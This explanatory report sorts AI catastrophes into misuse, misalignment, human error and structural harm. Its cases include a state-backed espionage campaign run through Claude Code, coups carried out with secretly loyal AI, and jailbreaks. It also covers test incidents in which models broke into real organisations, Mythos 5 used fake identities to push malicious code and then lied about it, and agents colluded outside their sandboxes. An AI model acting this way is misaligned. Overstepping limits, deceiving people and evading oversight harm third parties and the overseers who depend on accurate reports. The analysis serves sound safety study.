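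Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people often tacitly assume that fairly harmless groups train and control AI models. But a malevolent government could coerce the designers, and then it isn't obvious what the "developer's intent" is. A state that uses AI to attack an enemy's grid in a war it considers lawful might also reject the word "misuse". This report still counts such an attack as misuse, because people are deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Forecasters who count only unlawful harm should say so, since their estimates would be lower.

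### Can obedience be misalignment?

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to help him plan a murder, and it gives him competent help. He has clearly misused the assistant, but researchers disagree about whether it is misaligned.

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) uses "aligned" to mean intent-aligned, and compares such an AI to a human assistant who is trying to do what her employer wants. An assistant who buys apples because she believes her employer likes them is aligned with him even if he prefers oranges, because alignment concerns her motives and not her knowledge or ability. The definition doesn't require the employer to want good things, so the AI that helps the murderer is aligned with him as long as he is the operator.

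The best argument for defining alignment so narrowly is that it isolates a single engineering problem. Christiano separates getting an AI to *try* to do the right thing from working out which thing is right. He thinks the extra problems that broader definitions include are much less urgent and probably need totally different techniques. The narrow problem also seems to come first, because if engineers can't get an AI to try to do what anybody wants, they presumably can't get it to refuse murderers either.

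But the definition doesn't settle who the operator is. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano described an AI that tries to do what "you" want, then one that tries to do what "we" want, and then, as a stereotypical bad case, one working at cross purposes to humanity. The differences between these descriptions don't matter for his example, an AI that wants paper clips while humanity wants to flourish, but they matter a great deal for the murderer's assistant. Christiano also grants that a broader definition would be defensible.

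On one broader view, whether a model is misaligned depends on what its developer was trying to build. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the usual training methods, in which people or another AI rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Developers typically use these methods to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, and "harmless" includes withholding dangerous answers from users who ask for them. A model trained this way that helps a murderer is not behaving as its developer intended. It is even misaligned on Christiano's definition, if we treat the developer as the operator.

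*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* defends a strong form of this view. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. The essay argues that most jailbreaks are simple tricks, and that any human who understood "don't help people cause harm" would recognise a harmful request in disguise. Models still fall for such tricks after years of fixes, so they have apparently learned something narrower than the rule their developers meant to teach, a failure called "inner misalignment".

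A defender of the narrow definition can reply that a tricked model may have excellent motives, like the assistant who buys apples. This reply is good when the user has lied about facts the model cannot check, but weaker when the user has only disguised the wording, since a model must understand a disguised request fairly well to give a good answer to it.

A commenter on the essay has a different objection, which is that alignment is a property of an agent, so it makes no sense to apply it to a whole language model, which can play many characters. In the commenter's view, many jailbreaks replace the harmless assistant with a character who has no scruples, so the assistant is still aligned but is no longer the one answering. Many jailbreaks may well work this way, but that doesn't help the developer much, because the developer released the whole model and didn't want any of its characters to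 help murderers.

A still broader view is that an AI that harms humanity is misaligned with humanity, whoever gave the order. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat alignment as a match between an AI's goals and those of some group *A*, the "alignment target", and note that nothing limits how badly the AI may frustrate the aims of everyone outside *A*. An AI that helps the murderer kill his victim can therefore be aligned if *A* contains only the murderer, but it is misaligned if *A* contains every being whose interests matter morally, because *A* then includes the victim.

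The main attraction of this definition is that calling an AI "aligned" would then reassure the victim. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* observes that many researchers who call an AI "pretty aligned" mean only intent alignment, which should not reassure her. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly worry that the broad account of alignment that leading AI companies commonly promote may mislead people about what alignment work achieves in practice.

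One drawback is that an agent that answered to everybody would sometimes overrule people who aren't asking for anything wrong. It might cut off the factory manager's electricity because a hospital across the border needed it more, and a utility couldn't plan around an agent like that. Very little would count as misuse alone under this definition. The target may also change after the developer sets it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that users and designers can often overwrite a model's tendencies, so even people inside the original target are at risk.

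These views are all compatible with the same description of the murder and differ only in how they use the word "misalignment". The developer's view gives the most workable rule for counting cases. If the developer had trained the AI to refuse such orders, and the AI recognised this one and complied anyway, the case counts as misalignment as well as misuse. If the human deceived the AI, or nobody had tried to make it refuse, the case is misuse alone. A case that counts as both belongs in a broad count of misalignment but not a strict one, because one of the people directing the AI wanted exactly what happened.

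### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The rule is harder to apply to real events, because it may be unclear what the AI recognised. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

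People chose the targets and built the framework that directed the agents. They also approved the important steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to a break-in and the choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that this human work was 10–20% of the total effort, with perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. The AI did 80–90% of the tactical work largely by itself. It explored networks, found and exploited weaknesses, sorted the stolen data by intelligence value and wrote reports on what it had done. The operators told it they were security professionals testing defences, and they hid the wider plan from it.

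This is still misuse, however much of the work the AI did. If a landlord tells a demolition crew that an occupied house is empty, the landlord is the murderer, even though the crew does nearly all the work of killing the tenant. The counterfactual test gives the same result. If the operators had been honest security testers, there would have been no espionage. But the actual operators would probably still have carried out some espionage with an equally capable agent that had the same information and exactly the aims Anthropic intended, because they would have deceived that agent too.

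It is unclear how long the attackers could have kept the agent deceived. It worked for them across several days, and sorting an organisation's private data by its value to a spy is an odd task for someone testing defences. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and the company then banned the accounts. The agent doesn't seem to have ended the campaign by refusing. Perhaps an agent that had fully absorbed its training would have become suspicious earlier, in which case misalignment contributed too. The accounts of the division of labour and the deception also come from Anthropic, which has some interest in saying that its model was tricked. But if the model understood more than Anthropic believes, the campaign would still count as misuse, as well as misalignment.

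Similar campaigns followed. A malware catalogue lists 37 code names in the same style under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report.

The agent frequently overstated its findings to the spies and sometimes made things up, including credentials that didn't work, so they had to check its claims. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. Alignment that made the agent more honest would also have made it more useful to the spies.

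### When people use AI to seize power

GTG-1002 used AI to steal information, but a more ambitious group could use it to take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group or even one person could do this with systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

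Davidson and colleagues argue that dictators today need soldiers, civil servants and workers to cooperate with them, and that a plan will fail if too many of these people refuse to carry it out. AI systems that answer to a single leader could replace them, and strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. A leader might also have exclusive access to the most capable systems, which could plan the coup or take control of military robots already in service. They also note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

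The leader can also do this in secret, through a secretly loyal AI system, which appears to serve the law and the public while it advances one person's interests. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of the staff with AI systems that obey only him. He orders them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of systems. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually the armed forces buy systems that have inherited it. No other human has to know about the loyalty for this to happen. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Davidson and colleagues expect careful testing before any military deployment, but think a secret loyalty could be very hard to detect, especially if the company is technically far ahead of its overseers.

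They illustrate this with a story set in the 2030s. The head of a US government AI project makes all its systems secretly loyal to himself. During an international crisis, combat robots surround the White House. Military leaders can't override the robots, and the project's head declares himself head of state.

An outside observer would think this was an AI takeover, because the machines hid their aims during testing, disobeyed their lawful commanders and took control by force. Davidson and colleagues describe the two threats as closely analogous. In both, a superhuman AI seizes power, but in an AI takeover it does so for itself because it is misaligned and power-seeking, rather than for the small group that controls it.

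The coup still counts as misuse when we divide up the probability of catastrophe, because a person chose the aim and ends up with the power. A broad count of *misalignment* could include the case, since the government didn't intend its robots to besiege the White House. But a count of misaligned *takeover* should exclude it unless the AI systems later take power from that person and keep it.

An investigator who found a hidden aim in a military robot would often have trouble telling whether a conspirator had planted it or it had emerged in training without anybody wanting it. Prevention may not require knowing which. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, monitoring of AI activity and strong information security, and they expect similar measures to help against AI takeover. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a similar point about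 technical work in general, since many of the tools for monitoring AI behaviour overlap with those for monitoring users.

Davidson and colleagues also advise developers to include rules against helping with coups in the documents that describe how their models should behave. If an AI helps with a coup after its developer has adopted and trained in such a rule, it may be misaligned by the developer's standard, whereas without the rule the same AI would only have been obedient. The advice is sensible, but as developers become stricter, some coups would be added to the broad count of misalignment even though the coups themselves were no different.

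### Why better alignment can mean more misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung begin with an apparent dilemma. A misaligned AGI might disempower humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal, but an aligned AGI would give enormous power to whoever it was aligned with. They quote the philosopher Simon Friederich's argument that a completely aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want. A would-be dictator needs an AI that carries out long plans reliably, so an AGI that ignored him would be useless to him.

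They think there may be ways out of the dilemma. If an AGI were aligned with everybody, there would be nobody outside its alignment target to exploit. Alignment also comes in degrees, so an AGI might be aligned enough not to take over but not controllable enough for someone to use it in a coup. Partial alignment could also have the opposite effect, doing little to prevent a takeover while still allowing one catastrophic act of misuse. They also distinguish static alignment, where an AI's goals match somebody's current goals, from dynamic alignment, where the AI's goals change along with that person's. Dynamic alignment better protects against the AI drifting away from its overseers, but it is also much more useful to a conspirator whose plans change.

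So whether alignment work increases misuse depends on the techniques, and they are more pessimistic about those. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more likely to provide accurate dangerous information. Training it to be harmless makes this less likely, but users regularly get around that training, and a small amount of further training can remove it. Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by inserting particular patterns into its internal activity. Designers can use it to make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, but the same method can equally do the opposite. *The AI Alignment Paradox* similarly claims that "more virtuous AI is more easily made vicious", and describes how adversaries could exploit this by tampering with a model or its inputs.

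Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that a superhuman agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, but they doubt developers will build one. Customers want an assistant that does what they ask. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct its goals after building it, and a malicious overseer could use the same access to give it worse goals. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, commenters disagreed about much the same issue. One wanted AI systems to have enough of their own sense of a good purpose to resist anyone trying to subvert them. Another replied that if developers got those values wrong, nobody could change them afterwards.

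The trade-off argument is most convincing as a comparison between an obedient AGI and one that nobody can direct. Its implications are less clear for the next improvement to a model that already follows instructions well. If that improvement mainly makes the model better at refusing dangerous requests, it should reduce misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion "necessarily speculative" and stress that they examined only a few techniques. They don't conclude that alignment work should stop, since it may be worth doing even if it always adds some misuse. They expect many social measures to reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse, including less competitive pressure between developers, clearer liability and checks on customers.

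If they are even partly right, successful alignment work reduces the total probability of catastrophe but also moves some of it from misalignment to misuse. Suppose a forecaster considers 100 possible futures. Misaligned AI takes over in 20, people use AI to seize power in 5, and the other 75 avoid both. Better alignment then prevents half of the takeovers, but in 3 of those 10 futures somebody uses the now obedient AI to seize power instead. It also makes a successful coup possible in 2 of the 75 futures that would otherwise have avoided both outcomes.

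There are now 10 takeovers and 10 human seizures of power. The total has fallen from 25 to 20, although alignment prevented 10 takeovers, and misaligned takeover's share has fallen from 80% to 50%. In general, if alignment prevents *m* takeovers, a fraction *r* of those futures end in misuse instead, and *k* otherwise safe futures also become misuse catastrophes, then

change in the total = *k* − *m*(1 − *r*)

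Here that is 2 − 10 × 0.7 = −5. Alignment would increase the total only if it caused more than 7 catastrophes in futures that would otherwise have been safe. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of *r* or *k*.

Preventing human coups could make an AI takeover more likely. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that a successful human coup might end the race to build AI, and so prevent an AI takeover that would otherwise have followed. Another participant replied that this would be fairly rare. Somebody who attempts such a coup has to trust AI systems to seize power, and can't easily use humans to monitor them, because most humans oppose the plan. If the systems then hand the power back, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. A further reply was that handing power back might not be strong evidence of alignment, since misaligned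 systems might keep a human leader in place for as long as he was useful to them.

Two forecasters can therefore agree on how many people would like to use AI to seize power, and on how capable the AI will be, but give very different probabilities of misuse. The forecaster who expects alignment to succeed should usually give the higher probability.

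## When an AI carries out a mistaken human's orders

Most people who give an AI system a dangerous order mean no harm. The engineer who typed 2,100 megawatts instead of 1,200 wanted to keep the power on, and his agent overloaded the line because it was trying to help him. People also make more complicated mistakes than a wrong digit, and an agent can have better information than the person instructing it. If the agent can see that the person is making a mistake and would want to know, it helps more by telling them than by silently carrying out the order.

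### Four kinds of human error

An operator can be wrong about the facts. Suppose the engineer types 2,100 on purpose, because an old manual gives that as the line's limit. An agent that has seen only the manual has no reason to warn him. But if its instruments show the line overheating at 1,500 megawatts, it has evidence that the manual is wrong and could tell him before sending any more power.

An instruction can also leave out something the person cares about. The engineer tells the agent to cut this winter's fuel bill as far as it can, and the agent shuts down an expensive power station that supplies a hospital. He hadn't mentioned the hospital because it seemed too obvious. Any system capable of running a grid presumably knows that hospitals need electricity, so this agent could have predicted his objection without being told anything more.

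ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes two small cases of this sort that OpenAI has disclosed. In one, somebody asked a model for earnings figures. The model found exposed access keys and used them without permission, and when it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. In the other, a user wanted a source for an answer about lake sizes, so the model uploaded a file for itself to cite and didn't tell the user. Hardly anyone would think to forbid either action in advance.

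Sometimes the order is reasonable but the system is set up wrongly. Suppose an engineer wants to practise restarting the grid after a total shutdown, and tells the agent to run the exercise on a simulator. A colleague has mistakenly connected the agent to the real grid, so it cuts off a country's power while believing it is using the simulator. It may get clues, such as thousands of customer complaints, but a realistic simulator might include those too. It can check with the engineer only if somebody has given it a way to ask.

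The people in charge may instead know about the danger and accept it. Suppose the utility's managers have a report with an estimate that postponing repairs creates a 5% chance of a collapse this winter. They order the agent to postpone the repairs anyway, because repairs are expensive. If the agent has no further information about the risk and the grid collapses, the agent did what its operator wanted. It would be different if the agent's own estimate was 40% and it didn't tell the managers. They would then be wrong about the facts, and the agent would know it.

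### When a human mistake becomes misalignment

An operator's mistake becomes a case of misalignment when the agent foresees that the operator would object and goes ahead anyway, even though it could have asked, warned him or stopped.

If the agent doesn't know that the power station supplies a hospital, its part in the disaster is a mistake in Google DeepMind's sense. If it knows this, expects the engineer to be horrified, and shuts the station down anyway because he mentioned only fuel, it is misaligned. The engineer's error is the same in both cases. Christiano's apple-buying assistant would also stop being aligned with her employer if she knew he wanted oranges but bought apples because apples were on the shopping list.

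"Foresees" shouldn't mean "is certain". Suppose the agent thinks there is only a 2% chance that 2,100 is a typing error, but overloading the line would cost £50 million. The expected loss from obeying is 0.02 × £50 million, or £1 million, and a question would take up half a minute of the engineer's time. An agent that shared his aims would ask. In general, it would ask whenever

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the person is making a mistake he would want to correct, *L* is the loss if he is, and *c* is the cost of asking. That cost rises with every question, because an operator who gets forty an hour will stop reading them. So an agent that lets small misunderstandings pass can still be aligned.

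An agent that begins to see the problem and then talks itself out of it is harder to classify. Suppose the agent in the restart exercise notices signs that the grid is real, but accepts a weak argument that it must be the simulator because that lets it finish the job. When it opens the breakers, it may in some sense believe that nobody will be hurt. Under the counterfactual test, the case is misalignment if an equally capable agent that cared about the customers would have weighed the same evidence fairly and stopped, because the actual agent's false belief then came from its own dispositions. If the fair-minded agent would have been fooled too, the case is a mistake.

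### Krueger's objection to "accident"

Nobody wanted the collapse that followed the postponed repairs, so it would count as an accident in this report, but the word fits awkwardly when managers had read about the risk and accepted it. The AI researcher David Krueger makes this complaint about AI catastrophes in general in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He thinks calling a catastrophe an accident absolves the people who develop and deploy AI, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He thinks "misuse" doesn't fit either, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, though most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everybody for a large personal benefit. He objects mainly to using the two words as a dichotomy, which leaves no obvious place for this sort of recklessness.

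Several people replied that we blame each other for accidents all the time. John Wentworth associates the word "accident" with industrial accidents, where the risk was obvious and nobody dealt with it. Rohin Shah, the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" is the word that suggests nobody in particular was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes noted that the presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame.

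Rob Bensinger agreed that an accident can be someone's fault, but worried that the word suggests something minor. He also opposed switching to "recklessness", because researchers who don't *feel* reckless may conclude that the warning doesn't apply to them.

The replies are right about ordinary English, or at least much of it. But one commenter noted that road-safety specialists are dropping "accident" because it suggests an excuse, and Krueger finds that people who define the word broadly often reason as if it meant "unforeseeable". Writers can easily settle this part of the dispute by using "unintended harm" and saying separately whether anyone was careless.

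To find out whether they disagreed about anything else, Byrnes asked whether Krueger would still object if a browser extension replaced "accident" with a long phrase meaning only that the people who started the AI had not wanted the outcome. Krueger would, partly because he expects the confusion to continue, but also because he thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He argues that talk of accidents makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when the incentives push them to be less careful. Byrnes had been considering a single team trying to build a single AGI, and whether anybody could write a manual for building it safely. Krueger thinks this wrongly separates following the manual from the problem of coordinating rival developers.

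That depends on what would happen if a careful developer replaced a reckless one, not on the choice of words. If catastrophe would become much less likely, carelessness was the main cause. If a competitor would take the same risk a month later, the main cause was the incentives. Byrnes did agree that accident and misuse are a poor pair of categories for AGI. In his example, two countries fight a war with AGIs that do what their governments ask, and everybody dies in the crossfire.

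### Three real organisations in a simulated test

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during the tests. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

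The people involved managed to make most of the errors described above. They were wrong about the facts when they said the internet was out of reach, and they had misconfigured the machines. Their instructions set no limits on where to look for the hidden information. Anthropic adds that proper checks of the connections, or live monitoring, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. But nobody instructed a model to attack a real organisation, and the three models behaved differently when they got evidence that they were doing so:

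- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. It did this in four separate runs. In each of them it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before its removal. Early on, it had noted that this would be a real attack, and not acceptable, if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that the internet was fake, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
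- An internal research model broke into one company's application, later noticed that the machine had no connection with the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped without anyone telling it to.

The research model's break-in comes closest to pure human error, since the model acted on what people had told it and stopped when it found out they were wrong (although Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner). Opus 4.7 is a much worse case. Anthropic had described everything as a simulation, so finding a real target should have suggested that something had gone wrong, even though real companies sometimes agree to let testers attack them. What Opus 4.7 did after finding the target counts as misalignment as well as human error. So does Mythos 5's conduct, because it had seen the objection and then accepted a very poor reason to ignore it.

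Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed over the summer. In July, it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that surrounds a model). By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to poor operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, the company called these two issues "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*.

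The September review also revealed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, which made the exercise impossible to complete. It tried to quit eight times, but another misconfiguration prevented it. It then found a stranger's machine, broke in, and viewed somebody's personal information. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Anthropic later questioned the model about its target. In 79% of its answers, the model said that somebody had built the machine for the exercise. In the rest, it said that the machine was real but still part of the exercise. It never said that the owner was probably an unrelated third party.

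A human error had removed this model's best way to object, which is a good reason to judge it less harshly. The error doesn't fully excuse the model, because it could presumably have refrained from acting until the run ended.

### Nineteen actions that nobody ordered

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in its own tests that July and published its findings on 4 August. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most the models could do. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 19 in total. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

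In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. A person spotted the malicious code, and the project never accepted it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to correct the code, and tried to add the malicious part again. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

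Here people knowingly took the risk of an open internet connection. AISI had considered it acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Some of the instructions also mistakenly prohibited the route to the intended solution. XenoSpectrum says Mythos 5 received these instructions in 10 runs, a different 10 from those mentioned earlier, and tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of them. Nobody had told the agents to leave strangers alone, since it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

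None of this is an instruction to deceive anyone. The flawed instructions also can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because AISI found that they did the same in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

According to AISI, the evidence is mixed on how far Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. If it did understand, this was misalignment as well as human error, because it could easily have predicted that the testers would object. If it sincerely believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise, its lies were more like bluffs in a game, and the case would be closer to a mistake.

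XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis in October, and both found far less of this behaviour in newer models. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test, in which case they could still do the same harm when nobody was watching.

### Why these are not failure rates

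The AI agents went wrong in 10 of 122 runs (8%), but the rate differed greatly between models. Mythos 5 went wrong in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. None of these figures is a failure rate for a product that people can buy, as Eurasia Review also warns. AISI had removed filters that ordinary customers get, and had set a very difficult task that was sometimes impossible within the rules.

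The runs weren't independent, either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. If one run makes misconduct easier in later runs, ten bad runs are weaker evidence about a model's general tendencies than ten independent ones would be.

Anthropic's figures look much more reassuring, with six bad runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic chose those runs because the model *could* have obtained internet access, and a run in which it never came across a real target is weak evidence of what it would have done with one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no further cases of similar severity. The search is useful evidence that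 Anthropic hadn't missed many others, but 481 million would be a poor denominator for the rate of bad runs because many of the transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking.

The rate in ordinary use could be lower, since Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. But customers also write vague instructions and misconfigure their systems, and few review transcripts afterwards. Estimating the rate would require a representative sample of real tasks with the normal safeguards on. OpenAI likewise cautions that its six new cases don't show how often its models misbehave.

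### What the US definition of a control incident includes

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without anyone telling it to. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence" agents, but it isn't limited to superhuman systems. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order directed US agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

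The operator's limits can be "explicit or implicit", so an obvious limit counts even if the operator forgot to state it. AISI never told its agents not to deceive strangers, but it is hard to believe that deceiving them was part of the intended task. The guidance also lists exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration "introduced by human error" as an example of what an agent might do in a control incident, so Anthropic's four incidents still count despite the company's mistakes. If somebody had noticed the open connection before any model used it, that would probably have been a "near-miss", which the agencies define as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

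National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* interprets the definition as depending on whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. What the agent knew doesn't matter, so a count of control incidents will include both misaligned and misinformed agents.

| Case | Control incident? | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | No, because the agent followed its instructions | Human error |
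| Repairs knowingly postponed | No, because the managers ordered it | Human error, in the form of a risk knowingly taken |
| Hospital loses power, and the agent foresaw the objection | Probably, because nobody told it to cut off a hospital | Human error and misalignment |
| Agent secretly trained to open its breakers on a certain date | No, because the agencies count a planted backdoor as an instruction | Misuse |
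| Anthropic's research model, which stopped | Yes | Mostly human error |
| Claude Opus 4.6, which could not quit | Yes | Mostly human error, with some misalignment |
| Claude Opus 4.7, and Mythos 5's software package | Yes | Human error and misalignment |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's tests | Yes | Human error, and misalignment if it understood that the people were real |

### Does "rogue" shift the blame?

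News reports often describe the agents in these incidents as "rogue". Bernard Montel, a chief technology officer at the security company Tenable, objects to the word in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame*. He argues that models have no malice or free will, and that an agent which behaves unexpectedly is almost always doing what its developers optimised it to do, in a way they didn't anticipate. He says the word gives companies a scapegoat and distracts them from restricting what agents can access, and regulators from enforcing liability. Montel would hold the developer responsible for how the model behaves, and the business that deploys it responsible for what it can access.

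He is right that nothing in these incidents looks much like a rebellion. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But "misaligned" doesn't imply malice or free will. The grid agent that falsified its readings was also doing what its training had rewarded. And poor isolation can't fully explain why some models attacked strangers and others didn't. AISI ran all seven of its models with the internet open, and five of them took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs. The sample is small, but something about Mythos 5 itself seems to have made a difference.

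Mythos 5 has those dispositions because Anthropic trained it, so by Montel's own division of responsibility, calling the model misaligned puts blame on the company rather than excusing it. When Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to a misconfigured test, it shared the fault with the firm that built the test. By adding biased reasoning and recklessness as causes, it accepted blame for something that only its own training could fix.

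## When the harm comes from many AI systems together

In the reserve run, a dozen trading agents each followed their own firm's rules, and together they brought down a grid. AI systems can also do harm by cooperating against their owners' wishes, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Some researchers worry more about a slower process, in which people hand so much economic and political work to AI that they lose control of their future, even if no single system disobeys. Better alignment would probably have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but it is much less clear that it would prevent the other two kinds of harm.

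### Ten firms and a shared reserve

Suppose ten electricity firms each pay for part of a shared safety reserve, and each firm has an AI that decides whether to cut its contribution. A cut saves the firm £3 million but makes the grid less safe, which costs every firm £1 million, including the one that made the cut. A firm that cuts alone therefore gains £2 million.

But every firm faces the same choice. When *k* other firms cut, a firm ends up with 2 − *k* if it cuts too and −*k* if it doesn't. Cutting is better by 2 whatever the others do, so all ten AIs cut. Each firm then ends up with 3 − 10 = −7, instead of the 0 it would have had if none had cut.

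With *n* firms, a gain of *b* to the firm that cuts and a cost of *c* to every firm, this happens whenever

*c* < *b* < *nc*

Any one firm then benefits from making a cut, but the cut does more harm than good overall. If there were only two firms, with the same gains and costs, a cut would gain 3 and cost 2 in total, so there would be no problem. With four or more firms, each cut costs more than it gains.

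None of these AIs has disobeyed anybody. Ten equally capable and perfectly obedient AIs would make the same ten cuts, so the cause is structural under the counterfactual test. Replacing one manager with a public-spirited one would help only slightly, because the other nine cuts would still happen, leaving that manager's firm at −9 and the others at −6. A fine of more than 2 for each cut would solve the problem without changing the AIs.

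If we judge the AIs by what society intended, all ten are misaligned, even though each did exactly what its owner wanted. An AI that weighed the interests of all ten firms would never make a cut, because a cut gains 3 but loses 10. The case therefore counts as misalignment only under a broad definition.

An AI may leave its owner at −7 without having the wrong aims, though it arguably isn't serving him very well. All ten owners would happily sign an agreement not to cut, and a good lawyer would have suggested one. That is a good reason to hope that more capable AIs would do better, at least where somebody can enforce the agreement. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, say AI could help people settle such conflicts by finding new solutions, monitoring agreements or acting as a mediator. But they point out that the selfish incentives behind a conflict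 can also lead people to adopt AI to get ahead of their competitors.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide multi-agent failures by what the agents are trying to do and whether people want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents have the same goal but fail to act together. In one experiment, researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Models without this training failed in only 2 of 40. Both models had the goal of letting the ambulance through, so this isn't misalignment. The models made a mistake, or perhaps whoever put them on the same road did.

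*Conflict* happens when agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for somebody without being worse for anybody else. This meaning is much wider than the usual one because it includes the overuse of a shared resource as well as wars and lawsuits. Our ten electricity firms are therefore in conflict even if their managers get along.

*Collusion* is cooperation where people wanted competition, as in a market. How to classify it depends on who wanted it. Suppose the pricing AIs of ten petrol stations learn to keep their prices high together. If the owners welcome this, the AIs are aligned with them, and the customers are the victims. The collusion is misuse if an owner asked for it, and misalignment if the AIs are working together against their owners.

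Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting each other. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with the result people want. They also leave the alignment of individual systems out of their study and argue that aligning each agent with its own user can't prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. A forecaster who thinks mainly about very capable AI can therefore mostly ignore miscoordination, but not conflict or collusion.

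### What happened at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The Indian Express reports that the agents worked in separate sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and that OpenAI expected them to work independently. Instead, they found a way to communicate, divided up the work and shared what they discovered. They also got onto the internet.

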